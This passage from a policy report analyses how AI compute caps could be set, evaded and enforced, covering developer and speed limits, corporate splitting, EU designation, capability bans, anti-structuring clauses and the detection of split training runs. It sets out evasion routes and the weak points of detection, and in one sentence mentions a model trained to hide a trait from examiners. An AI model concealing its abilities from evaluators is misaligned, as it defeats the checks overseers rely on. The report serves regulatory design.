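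Because the developer cap resets each year, a developer could spend every year's allowance on the same model, which would have received 10^26 FLOP after ten years. A developer cap therefore has to be combined with a per-model or lineage cap.

#### Experiments

A developer cap would hurt research first, because it counts every failed run and every trial of a new method. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites a February 2026 Epoch AI analysis in which Emberson and Edelman reported that compute accounts for most of AI companies' expenses. But that spending can cover final training runs, experiments and serving users, and companies seldom publish the split, so it is hard to tell how much compute goes to research. The costs of the Thomson model, described earlier, suggest that the final run can be a small part of developing a model.

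*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation* estimates the compute used to develop past improvements in AI methods and calculates what share of them would fit under a given cap. If past trends continue to 2028, the median improvement that needs significant compute will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. A firm with 10^25 FLOP a year could then run ten projects of that size if it trained nothing else.

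So developers would have to trade research against products under the cap, but they could continue both. Some people who want a ban would welcome slower research, since better methods let developers do more with the compute they are allowed. But governments would have to set the allowance far lower to slow research much. Even caps at those 2028 medians, which are 10 to 100 times below the hardware and compute that developers used to train frontier models in 2025, would leave room for half of the improvements.

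Counting experiments toward a developer's compute allowance also restricts safety work. A team that wants to know whether a training method makes models deceptive may need to train dozens of models with and without it. The allowance could exclude such work, but then auditors would have to judge which experiments were really about safety. Casper and colleagues' exemption for risk-reducing updates has the same problem.

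#### Many small models

A firm that trained a thousand specialised models a year, for instance to read medical scans or forecast electricity demand, would reach 10^25 FLOP if each took 10^22. At the price used above, each would cost about $10,000. None would come within a factor of 100 of MIRI's cap, let alone the European threshold. Counting only models above a minimum size, say 10^23 FLOP, towards the developer's total would remove this burden. The ten siblings of case 4 would still count in full. But a developer could run any number of experiments just below the minimum, so drafters who want to restrict research would have to set it low.

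Cloud companies raise a similar problem, because a cloud company's customers may train thousands of models on its chips. The compute should count against the customer who orders the training and receives the weights. If it counted against the cloud company, a busy company would use up its allowance in days, and a customer could get more allowance by renting from several companies.

#### Serving users

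A cap on all of a firm's computing, including inference (running finished models), would limit how many customers it could serve. At two operations per parameter for each token, a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B could process about 12 trillion tokens a year with 10^25 FLOP, enough for about 12 million people using a million tokens each, or about 2,700 a day. A popular chatbot would put its developer over the legal cap, even though serving more people does not make the model more capable.

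Inference is hard to leave out of the count because it overlaps with training. In reinforcement learning, much of the compute goes into generating the answers that the model learns from, and this inference is part of training. A company could also save its model's exchanges with customers and train on them later. The cap should count any inference whose outputs the developer keeps for training. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the possibility that models will begin to learn continuously while people use them, in which case this rule would count all of that use as training.

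### Limits on speed

A limit on FLOP/s is an indirect limit on the total, because

total FLOP = speed × time

At 10^20 FLOP/s, a developer needs 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to perform 10^27 FLOP. At 10^19 FLOP/s, it needs a little over three years. A speed limit can therefore give governments time to notice a forbidden run before it finishes. It can't prevent the run, since any speed reaches any total eventually. The three plans from the opening table of caps all contain a limit of this general kind, but it applies to different things:

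| Plan | Limit on speed or hardware | What the limit covers | Cap on training | Time to reach the cap at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | 10^20 FLOP/s | Inference by one AI system | 10^27 FLOP | 116 days, if it covered training |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^19 FLOP/s | Processing speed | 10^27 FLOP | 3.2 years |
| MIRI draft | 16 H100 chips or equivalent | All uses outside monitored facilities | 10^24 FLOP | 2 years |

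Aguirre wants to limit how fast AI systems operate as well as how powerful they become. The speed limit applies to the compute used to produce a system's next output, divided by the time between outputs. It doesn't restrict training speed, so a company with a million H100s at 40 percent utilisation could use the full 10^27 FLOP for training in 29 days without breaking it. The limit also applies separately to each system of connected networks and software, so a firm could run ten unconnected systems, each just below it.

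Another part of Aguirre's plan does affect training speed. Chips in any fast-connected cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s, or roughly 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote authority to keep computing. The authority could refuse permission once a run approached the cap. This would meter the hardware regardless of what the cluster was doing.

Koopmanschap and Barten list the figure from Miotti and colleagues as a limit on processing speed. They put it in the same row as Aguirre's, which covers only inference, so their comparison does not show whether Miotti's covers training, inference or both. The numbers fit a limit on training. Miotti's plan would require a licence from 10^25 FLOP and 10^17 FLOP/s and ban anything above 10^27 FLOP and 10^19 FLOP/s. At both levels, reaching the compute total at the matching speed would take 3.2 years.

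Even so, Miotti's plan, *A Narrow Path*, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. In that time, a cluster running at 10^19 FLOP/s would perform 6.3 × 10^27 FLOP, six times the plan's limit on total compute, so the speed limit is useful only alongside that limit.

The law also has to define speed as either peak or achieved speed. Meta's 16,384 H100s have a combined peak of 1.6 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is above Miotti's limit, but at 40 percent utilisation they achieve 6.5 × 10^18, which is below it. Peak speed is better for a ban because an inspector can work it out from a list of chips. Achieved speed depends on the software, and a developer could report a low figure from a week when its chips ran inefficiently.

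A speed limit on each cluster would hardly restrict the firm in case 4. One cluster running at a full 10^19 FLOP/s would train the ten models in 104 days, and ten such clusters would train them all in under 11 days. If the limit applied to the combined speed of all the firm's clusters, training would take at least 104 days, but the ten models would be legal under either version.

#### The limit of 16 chips

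The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, has the strictest hardware limit of the three plans. Clusters outside monitored facilities could not exceed 16 H100s or the equivalent, whether used for training or inference. Inside monitored facilities, companies could keep serving users with existing models, and inspectors would first need to determine whether the chips were running old models or training new ones. The cluster limit therefore restricts where chips may be located, and training is also subject to separate FLOP limits.

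At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 16 chips would take two years to reach the draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP. But a firm could buy twenty sets of 16 for about $10 million and keep them in separate buildings. Each set would be legal by itself, and together they would perform 10^25 FLOP a year, ten times what the draft allows for any one run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that developers can get around cluster limits in general by dividing a run into smaller tasks that each obey the limit, even if the whole run exceeds a compute threshold, and that better methods for training over slow connections make this easier. The paper concludes that governments should use such limits only together with measures that track or restrict total compute over time.

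A cluster limit thus needs a rule against splitting a large cluster into permitted pieces. The rule can't be based only on distance or cables, because twenty buildings may be connected only by the ordinary internet. It has to add up chips that have the same owner or are used for the same training. Of the eight plans Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only MIRI's draft would consolidate chips in monitored facilities, which would at least deal with existing large clusters. Finding small clusters that an owner hides is a matter of enforcement.

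### Dividing the work among firms

Any allowance for a developer gives people a reason to create more developers. The firm in case 4 could set up ten subsidiaries, each of which trains one model and stays below 10^25 FLOP for the year. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this kind of evasion and point to four legal tools that deal with similar tricks:

- Veil piercing lets a court hold owners responsible for a company that they have used as a front.
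- Substantive consolidation lets a bankruptcy court pool the assets and debts of related companies.
- The integrated enterprise test in labour law treats companies as one employer if, for instance, they share management.
- Common control tests in banking law combine companies that answer to the same owner.

They expect these tools to work even better in AI, because so few companies are at the frontier that evasion would be obvious. That argument is persuasive for a trigger of $1 billion, but not for a cap of 10^25 FLOP a year, which thousands of companies could afford because it costs about $10 million at the price used above. The first two tools are also slow. A court usually pierces the veil after something has gone wrong, and by then the banned model would already exist. A cap needs a test that companies and inspectors can apply before training starts, which favours the common control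 test.

A parent company clearly controls a subsidiary it wholly owns, but it is much less clear whether an investor controls a company it partly owns. Suppose a technology company owns a fifth of each of ten start-ups. It may not control any of them, yet it could finance all ten and learn from their results. Lawmakers could lower the ownership threshold for counting companies together to, say, 10 percent, but investors would then stop at 9 percent. A very low threshold would group competitors together, since the same large funds often own a few percent of many rivals.

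A company could use contracts instead of ownership, paying nine unrelated companies to train models for it. Under the European rule that work done on a provider's behalf belongs to the provider, all of this training would count against the customer. Under the European Commission's guidelines, when a consortium has several organisations develop a model for it, the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself. Casper and colleagues go further and count firms with a formal agreement as one developer, which covers joint projects that have no coordinator.

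An agreement test has to specify how much of a joint training run's compute counts against each participant. Suppose each developer has an annual cap of 10^25 FLOP, and ten universities jointly train a model with 8 × 10^24. If the whole run counts against each university, each has 2 × 10^24 left for the rest of the year. If only a tenth counts against each, they keep nearly all of their allowances, but ten companies could then pool theirs to train a single model with 10^26. Dividing the compute is fairer, but it is safe only where a separate cap limits the compute used to train any one model.

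Some cooperation leaves no contract to find. Companies could swap weights, training code or experimental results informally, and that exchange is what makes ten siblings more useful than ten unrelated models. A cap could therefore treat firms as one developer when they share unpublished material of this kind for training. The three tests would give these results:

| Arrangement | Common control | Formal agreement | Shared unpublished material |
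|---|---|---|---|
| Ten subsidiaries of one parent that pool their results | One developer | One developer if they have a contract | One developer |
| A contractor trains a model for a client | Separate | One developer | One developer |
| Ten start-ups with the same minority investor swap results informally | Separate | Separate | One developer |
| A firm publishes weights and a stranger trains them further | Separate | Separate | Separate |

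The sharing test is the hardest to escape, because firms can avoid it only by giving up most of the benefit of working together. It is also the hardest to prove, and it could apply to innocent contact. Engineers who change jobs take their experience with them, and it would be absurd to merge two companies' compute allowances whenever one hired from the other. The test should therefore cover files and records that pass between companies, but not what people remember. For most companies, the control and agreement tests would be enough, and the sharing test would be used only against deliberate schemes.

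Mergers and sales of companies also complicate the count. If two firms have each used 9 × 10^24 FLOP this year and then merge, the new company is immediately over its allowance, even though all their training was legal at the time. The law could allow this as long as the company does no more training that year. A firm that has used up its allowance could also sell a laboratory to its managers, who would start with a full allowance. To prevent this, the new company's total should include compute already used by the staff and chips it takes over, at least until the next yearly reset.

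The last row of the table is the relay in case 5. A yearly cap of 10^25 allows every run in it, however many unrelated firms take a turn. Counting the firms' compute together would mean treating everyone who downloads a public model as part of the company that released it. Only a compute total that stays with the weights, as in per-model or lineage accounting, can stop the relay, and only if the law doesn't exempt open releases.

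## Legal powers to catch models that stay under the number

Every counting rule leaves something out, and a developer who knows what it leaves out can plan around it. The relay in case 5 passes a yearly cap on each firm, and publishing synthetic data lowers the European total. Legislators can respond by giving someone the power to act against a model whose count is below the limit. Existing laws and drafts contain four kinds of power that could do this:

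| Power | Example | Who decides | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designating individual models | EU AI Act | European Commission | The Commission must justify its decision |
| Approving training methods | MIRI draft agreement | Authorities of the coalition of member countries | The developer must show that its methods are on a list |
| Banning certain abilities | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a US bill | A new federal department, and the courts | The developer, to get approval; prosecutors, to get a conviction |
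| Punishing avoidance | US law on cash reports | The courts | Prosecutors must prove the purpose |

### Designation by the European Commission

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The European Commission may also designate a model below that figure as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists the criteria: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, the results of capability tests, the model's reach among businesses, and the number of registered users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

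The provider of a model above the threshold has to show that the model is not among the most advanced, but the Commission has to give reasons for designating a model below it. The provider of a designated model can challenge those reasons in the EU courts. It can also ask the Commission to reconsider, but only after six months and only by citing reasons that have arisen since the decision.

The Commission could therefore designate the student model in case 3, at 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, if it performed as well as models above the threshold. The Commission would not need to know that the student had a teacher, or how much compute the teacher took.

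The Commission's guidelines also allow exceptions to a lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP. A model trained with more compute than that normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP doesn't count if it can only play chess, and a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP does count in the exceptional case that it can do a wide range of tasks well.

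The Commission does not appear to have designated any model below the threshold. A designation should be public, since the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. But the Commission's powers to inspect models and impose fines began only in August 2026, so it is too early to conclude that it won't use its power to designate.

Designation works less well with a ban than with a threshold, because it relies on test results, which exist only once there is a model to test, and user numbers, which exist only once the model is on the market. A regulator could still order the developer to delete the weights or lock them away, but it could not fairly punish the developer for training that was legal at the time. This limits what a developer can lose by avoiding the cap. At Pistillo and Villalobos's price of about $100 million for 10^26 FLOP, a developer who trains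 a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP risks about $9 million, and keeps the model if the regulator never acts.

### Approved methods and restricted research

The MIRI draft controls how developers train as well as how much. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP may use only approved methods, and Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors check the methods against a whitelist. They want the list mainly to expose secret research, because a new method in a monitored run would be evidence that someone had been doing research the agreement restricts. Most laws allow whatever they do not forbid, but under a whitelist, a developer whose method is missing has to wait until someone adds it.

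Merging and distillation are both well known, so a list that excluded only new methods would include them. It isn't clear that either would always need to be on it. Averaging four models with 100 billion parameters each takes about 4 × 10^11 operations, 25 billion times fewer than the 10^22 at which approval begins. It probably doesn't count as a training run either, because the draft defines one as a process that optimises parameters, and plain averaging doesn't optimise them. A developer could train every branch under inspection with approved methods and merge the branches afterwards. Merging would need to be on the list only if it happened inside a monitored run, or if training a router to join the branches took more than 10^22 FLOP.

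With distillation, the answer depends on what the teacher supplies. A student that learns from the teacher's probabilities needs a different loss function, which inspectors would see in the code. If the teacher writes text instead, the student can learn from it by ordinary pre-training, and nothing in the code looks unusual. Inspectors would have to recognise the method from the data. Below 10^22 FLOP they would not see the data either, and that is enough to train a student with 7 billion parameters on about 240 billion tokens of teacher text:

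6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2.4 × 10^11) ≈ 10^22 FLOP

To block these routes, the whitelist would have to cover where the data and starting weights came from, and what the developer may do with the weights after the run. It could then allow distillation only from teacher models that governments had registered before the agreement, and merging only when the distinct runs' total compute stayed under the cap. But those conditions are rules for counting compute, so a whitelist would still need good counting rules to enforce.

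The draft also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that it is necessary here because the compute needed for a given capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. A single discovery can reduce it by more than that. They cite an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of 7.2. They also think a ban could be enforced, since only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, and governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers.

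Research on distillation shows how hard it would be to distinguish legitimate work from evasion. Busbridge and colleagues published a formula that helps companies make models that are cheap to run, which the draft is presumably meant to allow. A developer under a cap could use the same formula to divide compute between a teacher and a student. Officials would have to decide which use mattered more, and researchers would want to know their decision before starting work.

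Finally, the parties could change the thresholds after the agreement took effect. The Executive Council that governs the agreement would begin with only the United States and China, and Scher and colleagues kept the number of parties needed for a change small so that the agreement could respond quickly. If methods kept improving threefold a year, the parties would have to lower the 10^24 limit to about 1.2 × 10^22 after four years to hold it to the same capability, which is almost the level at which approval begins. Another discovery as large as the transformer would require an immediate cut from 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^23.

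Lowering a limit is a good response to general progress, because everyone benefits from better methods, but if only one developer has found a trick, it unfairly restricts everyone who did not use it. Regulators would also need a rule for runs in progress, because a developer with permission for 9 × 10^23 FLOP could be halfway through when the limit dropped below what the run had already used.

### Bans on abilities

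The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would apply to AI systems based on what they can do. It has not become law, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. ControlAI drafted a British bill with a similar aim, but Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that private members' bills of this kind very rarely become law.

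The American bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which Cappelletti describes as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Sanders and Casar's summary from before the bill's introduction, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it more broadly, as systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. Either the sponsors narrowed the definition or Cappelletti's news report shortened it.

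The words about easy modification could cover a developer who splits a run by stopping just short of the forbidden ability and saving the checkpoint. But a further run like those in case 1, with 7 × 10^24 FLOP, would cost about $7 million at the price used above. That is easy for a large company but unaffordable for most people who might download the weights.

The bill goes further with a ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article critical of the bill, these are any characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one. Reason and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) between them describe five of the six traits on the bill's list, which are the capacity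 to:

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- circumvent restrictions to hack into computers
- help people to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

A test of this kind applies however the model was made, so it covers more than any rule that counts compute. It covers a model that a developer trained in stages, merged or distilled, and because the bill applies to systems, it could also cover several models working together.

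The drawback is that the line is very hard to find. The Commission says in its guidelines that a precise list of the capabilities that make a model general-purpose is "not feasible", and a list of capabilities that might one day lead to superintelligence is surely harder to write. The bill's sponsors say that today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. If so, as Reason points out, the bill would outlaw models that leading companies already have. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, but almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie, and the bill's wording may not exclude that kind of deception.

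Acceleration is difficult to measure as well. Reason cites a November estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. It is unclear whether doubling the pace counts as "greatly" accelerating it, and it would be hard to tell which of the company's models was responsible.

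Under the bill, developers would submit their plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before starting work, and would need its approval before releasing an advanced system. The developer would have to persuade the department, but in a criminal trial the prosecution would have to prove that the system had a forbidden trait. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, and Reason reports that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The recklessness standard is well justified, because without it a developer could avoid testing a model and then plead ignorance. But combined with the words "could lead to", it means people would have to foresee which abilities matter in a technology that does not yet exist, and risk prison if they guess wrong.

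An ability test, like designation, comes after a model has been trained, and a company could train the model to hide a trait from examiners. A compute cap can prevent a dangerous model from being trained, though it also stops some harmless ones.

### Clauses against avoidance

Lawmakers can also keep the compute cap and add a clause against getting around it. The law would then treat anyone who arranges their work in order to stay below the cap as if they had exceeded it. Similarly, Sanders and Casar's summary says the bill would penalize attempts to circumvent its bans. Two older laws show what such a clause needs.

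#### Splitting cash deposits

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. Section 5324 of Title 31 of the US Code makes it a crime to structure transactions "for the purpose of evading the reporting requirements". Someone who splits $30,000 into four deposits of $7,500 for that purpose can go to prison for up to five years, even if the money was legally earned and no bank had to report any of the deposits. AI policy researchers have borrowed the term, using *compute structuring* to mean dividing a workload into pieces, or among several cloud providers, so that no piece reaches a reporting threshold.

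Purpose is difficult to prove, and the courts and Congress have disagreed about what prosecutors should have to show. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a gambler who owed a casino $160,000 had bought cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each at several banks. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew that structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year. Prosecutors now have to prove that the defendant knew about the reporting duty and meant to evade it.

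The law is workable because banks keep exact records of every deposit and must report suspicious patterns, and because few people have another reason to make a string of deposits just under $10,000. One exception is a shop whose insurance covers only $10,000 in cash, which will go to the bank whenever its till approaches that sum. After the Internal Revenue Service seized money from small businesses with lawful incomes, Congress in 2019 limited the agency's seizures for structuring to money that came from an illegal source or was structured to conceal another crime.

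Developers usually have innocent reasons for splitting, combining or distilling training runs. They train in stages so that they can test a model between runs and add new data. Cohere merged models so that its teams could work separately, and most large companies distil their best models to make cheaper ones. A developer who did any of these things to escape a cap could truthfully give an ordinary reason as well. A clause that required avoidance to be the only purpose would therefore catch almost nobody, but if any thought of the cap were enough, nearly every developer would be caught. The EU's 2016 directive against tax avoidance uses a test between these two. It applies when a tax advantage is "the main purpose or one of the main purposes" of an arrangement that lacks valid commercial reasons.

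The clause must also not catch developers who obey the cap by using less compute. A developer who wanted to train with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP but uses 9 × 10^24 to stay below the limit has done what the law requires. The clause must therefore apply only when the developer benefits from compute that the count leaves out. It could read: "Compute that contributed to a model counts towards the cap if the developer arranged the training mainly so that the compute would not count."

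An anti-avoidance clause would add little against staged training, which per-model accounting covers whatever the developer's motive. It would be more useful against unusual conduct that exploits how compute is counted. For example, publishing its own synthetic data can lower a developer's European total, but it also gives the data to competitors, which makes little commercial sense unless the developer wanted the reduction. The same is true of a company that sells a laboratory to its managers a week after using up its yearly allowance. In such cases the law could presume avoidance and let the developer prove another reason. For ordinary staging, merging and distillation, the regulator should have to prove that the purpose was avoidance.

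#### Grouping nuclear explosions

In 1976 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty on underground nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals. It forbids any individual explosion above 150 kilotons and sets separate limits for a "group explosion", which means two or more explosions no more than five seconds apart, at points that can be connected by straight lines of up to 40 kilometres each. A group may exceed 150 kilotons in total only if the other country can identify each explosion and determine its yield. No group may exceed 1.5 megatons, ten times the individual limit.

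There were also ordinary reasons to set off several explosives together. In 1973 the United States fired three at once in a single well in Colorado to try to release natural gas. The treaty defines a group by the time and distance between explosions, regardless of motive, and allows a larger group if observers can measure its parts. This rule was practical because the treaty had only two parties and seismometers can detect the explosions from far away. However, it has never had a real test, because the treaty took effect in December 1990, two years after the last Soviet peaceful explosion.

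Training has no equivalent of the treaty's limits of five seconds and 40 kilometres, because two runs can take place a year apart on different continents and still produce one model. Weights or outputs pass from one run to the other, so a rule would have to use this lineage, rather than time or distance, to decide which runs count together.

The comparison also fails because two runs on the same weights add up, while two 100-kiloton explosions a week apart do not amount to one of 200. The treaty could safely ignore explosions more than five seconds apart, but a cap can't ignore later runs. The treaty's higher limit for groups would therefore be a mistake for case 1, where it would allow a single model built with a total of 3 × 10^25 FLOP. It would fit case 4 much better. Ten unrelated models with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each come to 9 × 10^25, just inside a group limit of ten times the cap, and inspectors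 could check that no weights or outputs passed between them.

### Certainty for developers and reach for regulators

Developers have good reason to want a fixed number, since they commit money and chips months before a model exists. People should also be able to know what counts as a crime before they act, above all when the penalty is 20 years in prison. A vague power lets an official ignore a friendly company's model and designate a critic's. Vagueness is more dangerous in a treaty, because if the United States and China disagree about whether a model is too capable, each can accuse the other of cheating, whereas both can check a compute total.

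Regulators can defend a discretionary power by arguing that developers see a fixed rule before choosing how to train, so they can always adjust to it. Amending a law takes years, while a developer can change its training plan quickly. Under a ban, one successful evasion may be enough to cause the harm. The discretionary power also creates uncertainty for only a few companies, since someone training with 10^22 FLOP has little to fear from a power aimed at models near 10^25. Companies close to the cap would probably leave a margin, which would lower the cap a little in practice, but supporters of a ban would be unlikely to object.

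The two sides are partly arguing about different consequences, since certainty matters most for punishing developers and broad reach matters most for stopping models. A ban could therefore reserve prison and large fines for developers who exceed the number, conceal compute, or provably arrange their training to avoid the count. Designation and ability tests would lead only to orders about what the developer does next, such as to stop training, keep the weights secure or delete them. A developer could still take the gamble described above, risking the price of the run and months of work, but a regulator who acted quickly a few times would make that gamble unattractive.

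Advance rulings would restore some of the certainty. A developer with an unusual plan could describe it to the regulator and receive a binding answer before training began. Regulators could issue these rulings when they approve runs under the MIRI draft or review plans under the American bill. The ruling would protect the developer from punishment as long as the description was accurate, but the regulator could still order the developer to stop if the model turned out to be more capable than expected. Few organisations train models above 10^24 FLOP, so a regulator that accepted requests only above that size could probably answer them within weeks. Developers would have to reveal their plans to get a ruling, and those who intended to evade the cap would not ask for one.

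## Detecting splitting that has not been declared

A developer who splits a training run to stay under a cap is unlikely to report it, so the regulator needs evidence from elsewhere. The facts it has to establish depend on the unit of counting:

| Unit | What the regulator must find out | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Run | How many chips worked together, and for how long | Cloud bills, power meters, chip logs |
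| Model | Which runs changed the same weights | Saved weights, training records |
| Lineage | Which earlier models supplied weights or training data | Training records, tests on the finished models |
| Developer | Everything an organisation and its affiliates trained | Company accounts, cloud bills, ownership registers |

Cloud bills provide much of the information needed to count compute by run or by developer. They don't show whether two jobs trained the same weights, which is needed to count compute by model, or which model generated the training data, which may be needed to count it by lineage.

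### Checking declared totals

Erben and colleagues suggest comparing a developer's two compute estimates, one from the model's design and one from the hardware, and treating a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of false reporting. This would do little to detect splitting. The developer in case 1 exceeds the cap only threefold, which is within that margin. And if it reports only the first run, both estimates will be correct for that run and will agree.

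A regulator can also estimate a model's training compute from its test scores, since scaling laws predict roughly how well a model with a given amount of training should perform. Erben and colleagues mention this for spot checks on models that developers declare as clearly below the threshold. The method could expose staged, merged and distilled models, but better training methods also raise scores. In case 1, the true total is 3.3 times the compute of the first run. If training methods double in efficiency every nine months, ordinary progress would produce a gap of that size in about sixteen months. A surprisingly good score is therefore a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove that the developer used undeclared compute.

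Employees often know which checkpoint a run started from and where its data came from, so they could supply evidence for any unit of counting. The EU's whistleblower directive already protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. Erben and colleagues leave open whether that protection is enough.

### Reports from cloud companies

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which record the hardware and hours each customer uses for billing. Regulators could require these companies to identify large customers, including their corporate structure and ultimate owners, much as banks must identify theirs. The revoked Executive Order 14110 called for a basic version of this rule, covering foreign customers who trained powerful models on American clouds. Europe would find such a rule hard to enforce alone, because about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and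 colleagues therefore also consider a voluntary version, in which developers ask their cloud company for usage data to prove that they complied.

The fullest argument that such records could expose compute structuring comes from Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, a paper for the AAAI conference. It makes five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud companies can host the largest training runs.
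- They can measure each job's size and data traffic without reading the customer's code or data.
- They know who their customers are.
- They report large jobs to one another or to a central regulator.
- Developers want a new model within about 18 months.

In the first of the method's two steps, the cloud company compares each job with thresholds for total operations, operations per second and bandwidth between machines. It classifies a job above all three as training, and a job above one or two as potentially training. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist would examine jobs of 10^24 operations or more, to catch the pieces of a split run.

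The second step adds up each customer's suspicious jobs, combining jobs that follow one another and simultaneous jobs that exchange a lot of data. If the combined total or speed is too high, the customer is inspected. Seferis and Fist argue that disguising a job doesn't help, because a disguise can only add activity to the operations that training needs. They accept extra false alarms in order to miss fewer real runs.

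Reports from a single cloud company aren't enough to detect a run split across several. Suppose the developer in case 1 used a different cloud company for each of its four runs. Each company would have a record of one job below the cap, and only someone with all four records could add them up to 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The companies could pool their reports under customer codes instead of names, but they would all have to use the same code for a customer and its subsidiaries. Seferis and Fist think the main obstacle is political, because the United States, the EU and China would have to agree on a common system.

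With pooled reports, the method would flag case 1. It would also flag the ten siblings of case 4 if one customer trained them in succession, because the bills for ten unrelated models look like the bills for one model trained in ten stages. An inspector would have to examine the weights to tell the two situations apart. The method would miss the relay in case 5 because the two firms are separate customers.

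Seferis and Fist say their method could fail to detect parallel training that exchanges almost no data. Their example is Branch-Train-MiX, described earlier, which trains copies of a model separately and joins them with a router. They doubt that it works for the largest models, on which nobody had tested it. Still, this gap leaves open the merging route in case 2. To close it, the regulator would have to add up all of a customer's training compute, whether or not the jobs communicate, which amounts to counting compute by developer.

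The paper reasons that detection is "probably both feasible and practical" but reports no experiment. The conclusion is also more plausible for high thresholds than for low ones. Seferis and Fist want the speed threshold set low enough that a forbidden model would take at least three years to train at speeds below it. For a 10^26 FLOP training run, that means a threshold of about 10^18 FLOP/s, roughly what 2,700 H100 chips deliver at 40 percent utilisation. For the 10^24 FLOP cap in MIRI's draft, it means 27 chips, and far more than ten companies can supply that many. A developer that owns its data centres would also be reporting on itself.

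Researchers have since tested whether measurements can distinguish training from other work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) builds the kind of classifier that Seferis and Fist's method needs, using data that software can read from the machine. It cites an earlier tool that recognised inference with 87 to 93 percent accuracy but slowed the work at least thirteenfold.

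Inspectors can measure power use without relying on the operator's software. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip running 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. A classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Measurements of a whole data centre are less reliable. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that all five non-training loads chosen as a test scored as training, because their power use followed a similar rhythm. Inspectors can therefore use power readings to decide where to look, but not to identify the weights.

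### Records of the weights

To apply a per-model count, a regulator has to connect runs that may be months apart and on different clusters. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by Yonadav Shavit, proposed a way to do this that most later schemes build on. Its name refers to DeepMind's Chinchilla model, and its target was a training run of about 10^25 FLOP. The scheme has three parts:

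1. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the piece of the model in its memory, or a short code computed from it (a hash).
2. The developer keeps a training transcript, which records the data, the settings and the intermediate weights.
3. Inspectors take the logs of a sample of chips and check them against the transcripts. A snapshot that fits no transcript points to a run that the developer did not declare.

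Inspectors must also know which chips exist, so the plan includes tracking them from the factory.

A developer could invent a training transcript, so inspectors need to test whether the training it describes could have produced the weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes two such tests. Inspectors can repeat short segments of the training and check whether they get the recorded weights. They can also check the model at each stage for memorization of the data it was supposedly just trained on.

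These records would settle case 1. If a run's first weights are identical to the last weights of an earlier run, the two belong together, however long the pause between them. An inspector can confirm merging just as clearly by repeating the averaging. Distillation is harder to prove from these records, because the transcript contains the text that the student learned from but not necessarily the name of the model that wrote it.

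In June 2025 Scher and Thiergart estimated that logging weights on chips was one to five years away and that proving transcripts was one to three years away. Researchers have since built parts of such a system. *AIBoMGen* (2026) is a working prototype that signs and hashes training records automatically, but it handles only simple models for tables and images. *OVIG* (2026) looks for evidence of honest training in the gradients, which determine how each weight changes. It explains that simpler checks are difficult because heavily optimised training rarely gives exactly the same result twice, and cryptographic proofs still require too much computation for routine use on large models.

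*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a cluster when rival countries may not trust each other's chips. It does not cover undeclared clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) assesses a design in which a sealed processor next to the AI chips counts operations without counting any twice. Existing secure hardware is a starting point, but a version that could withstand a determined government still needs research.

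### Finding undeclared chips

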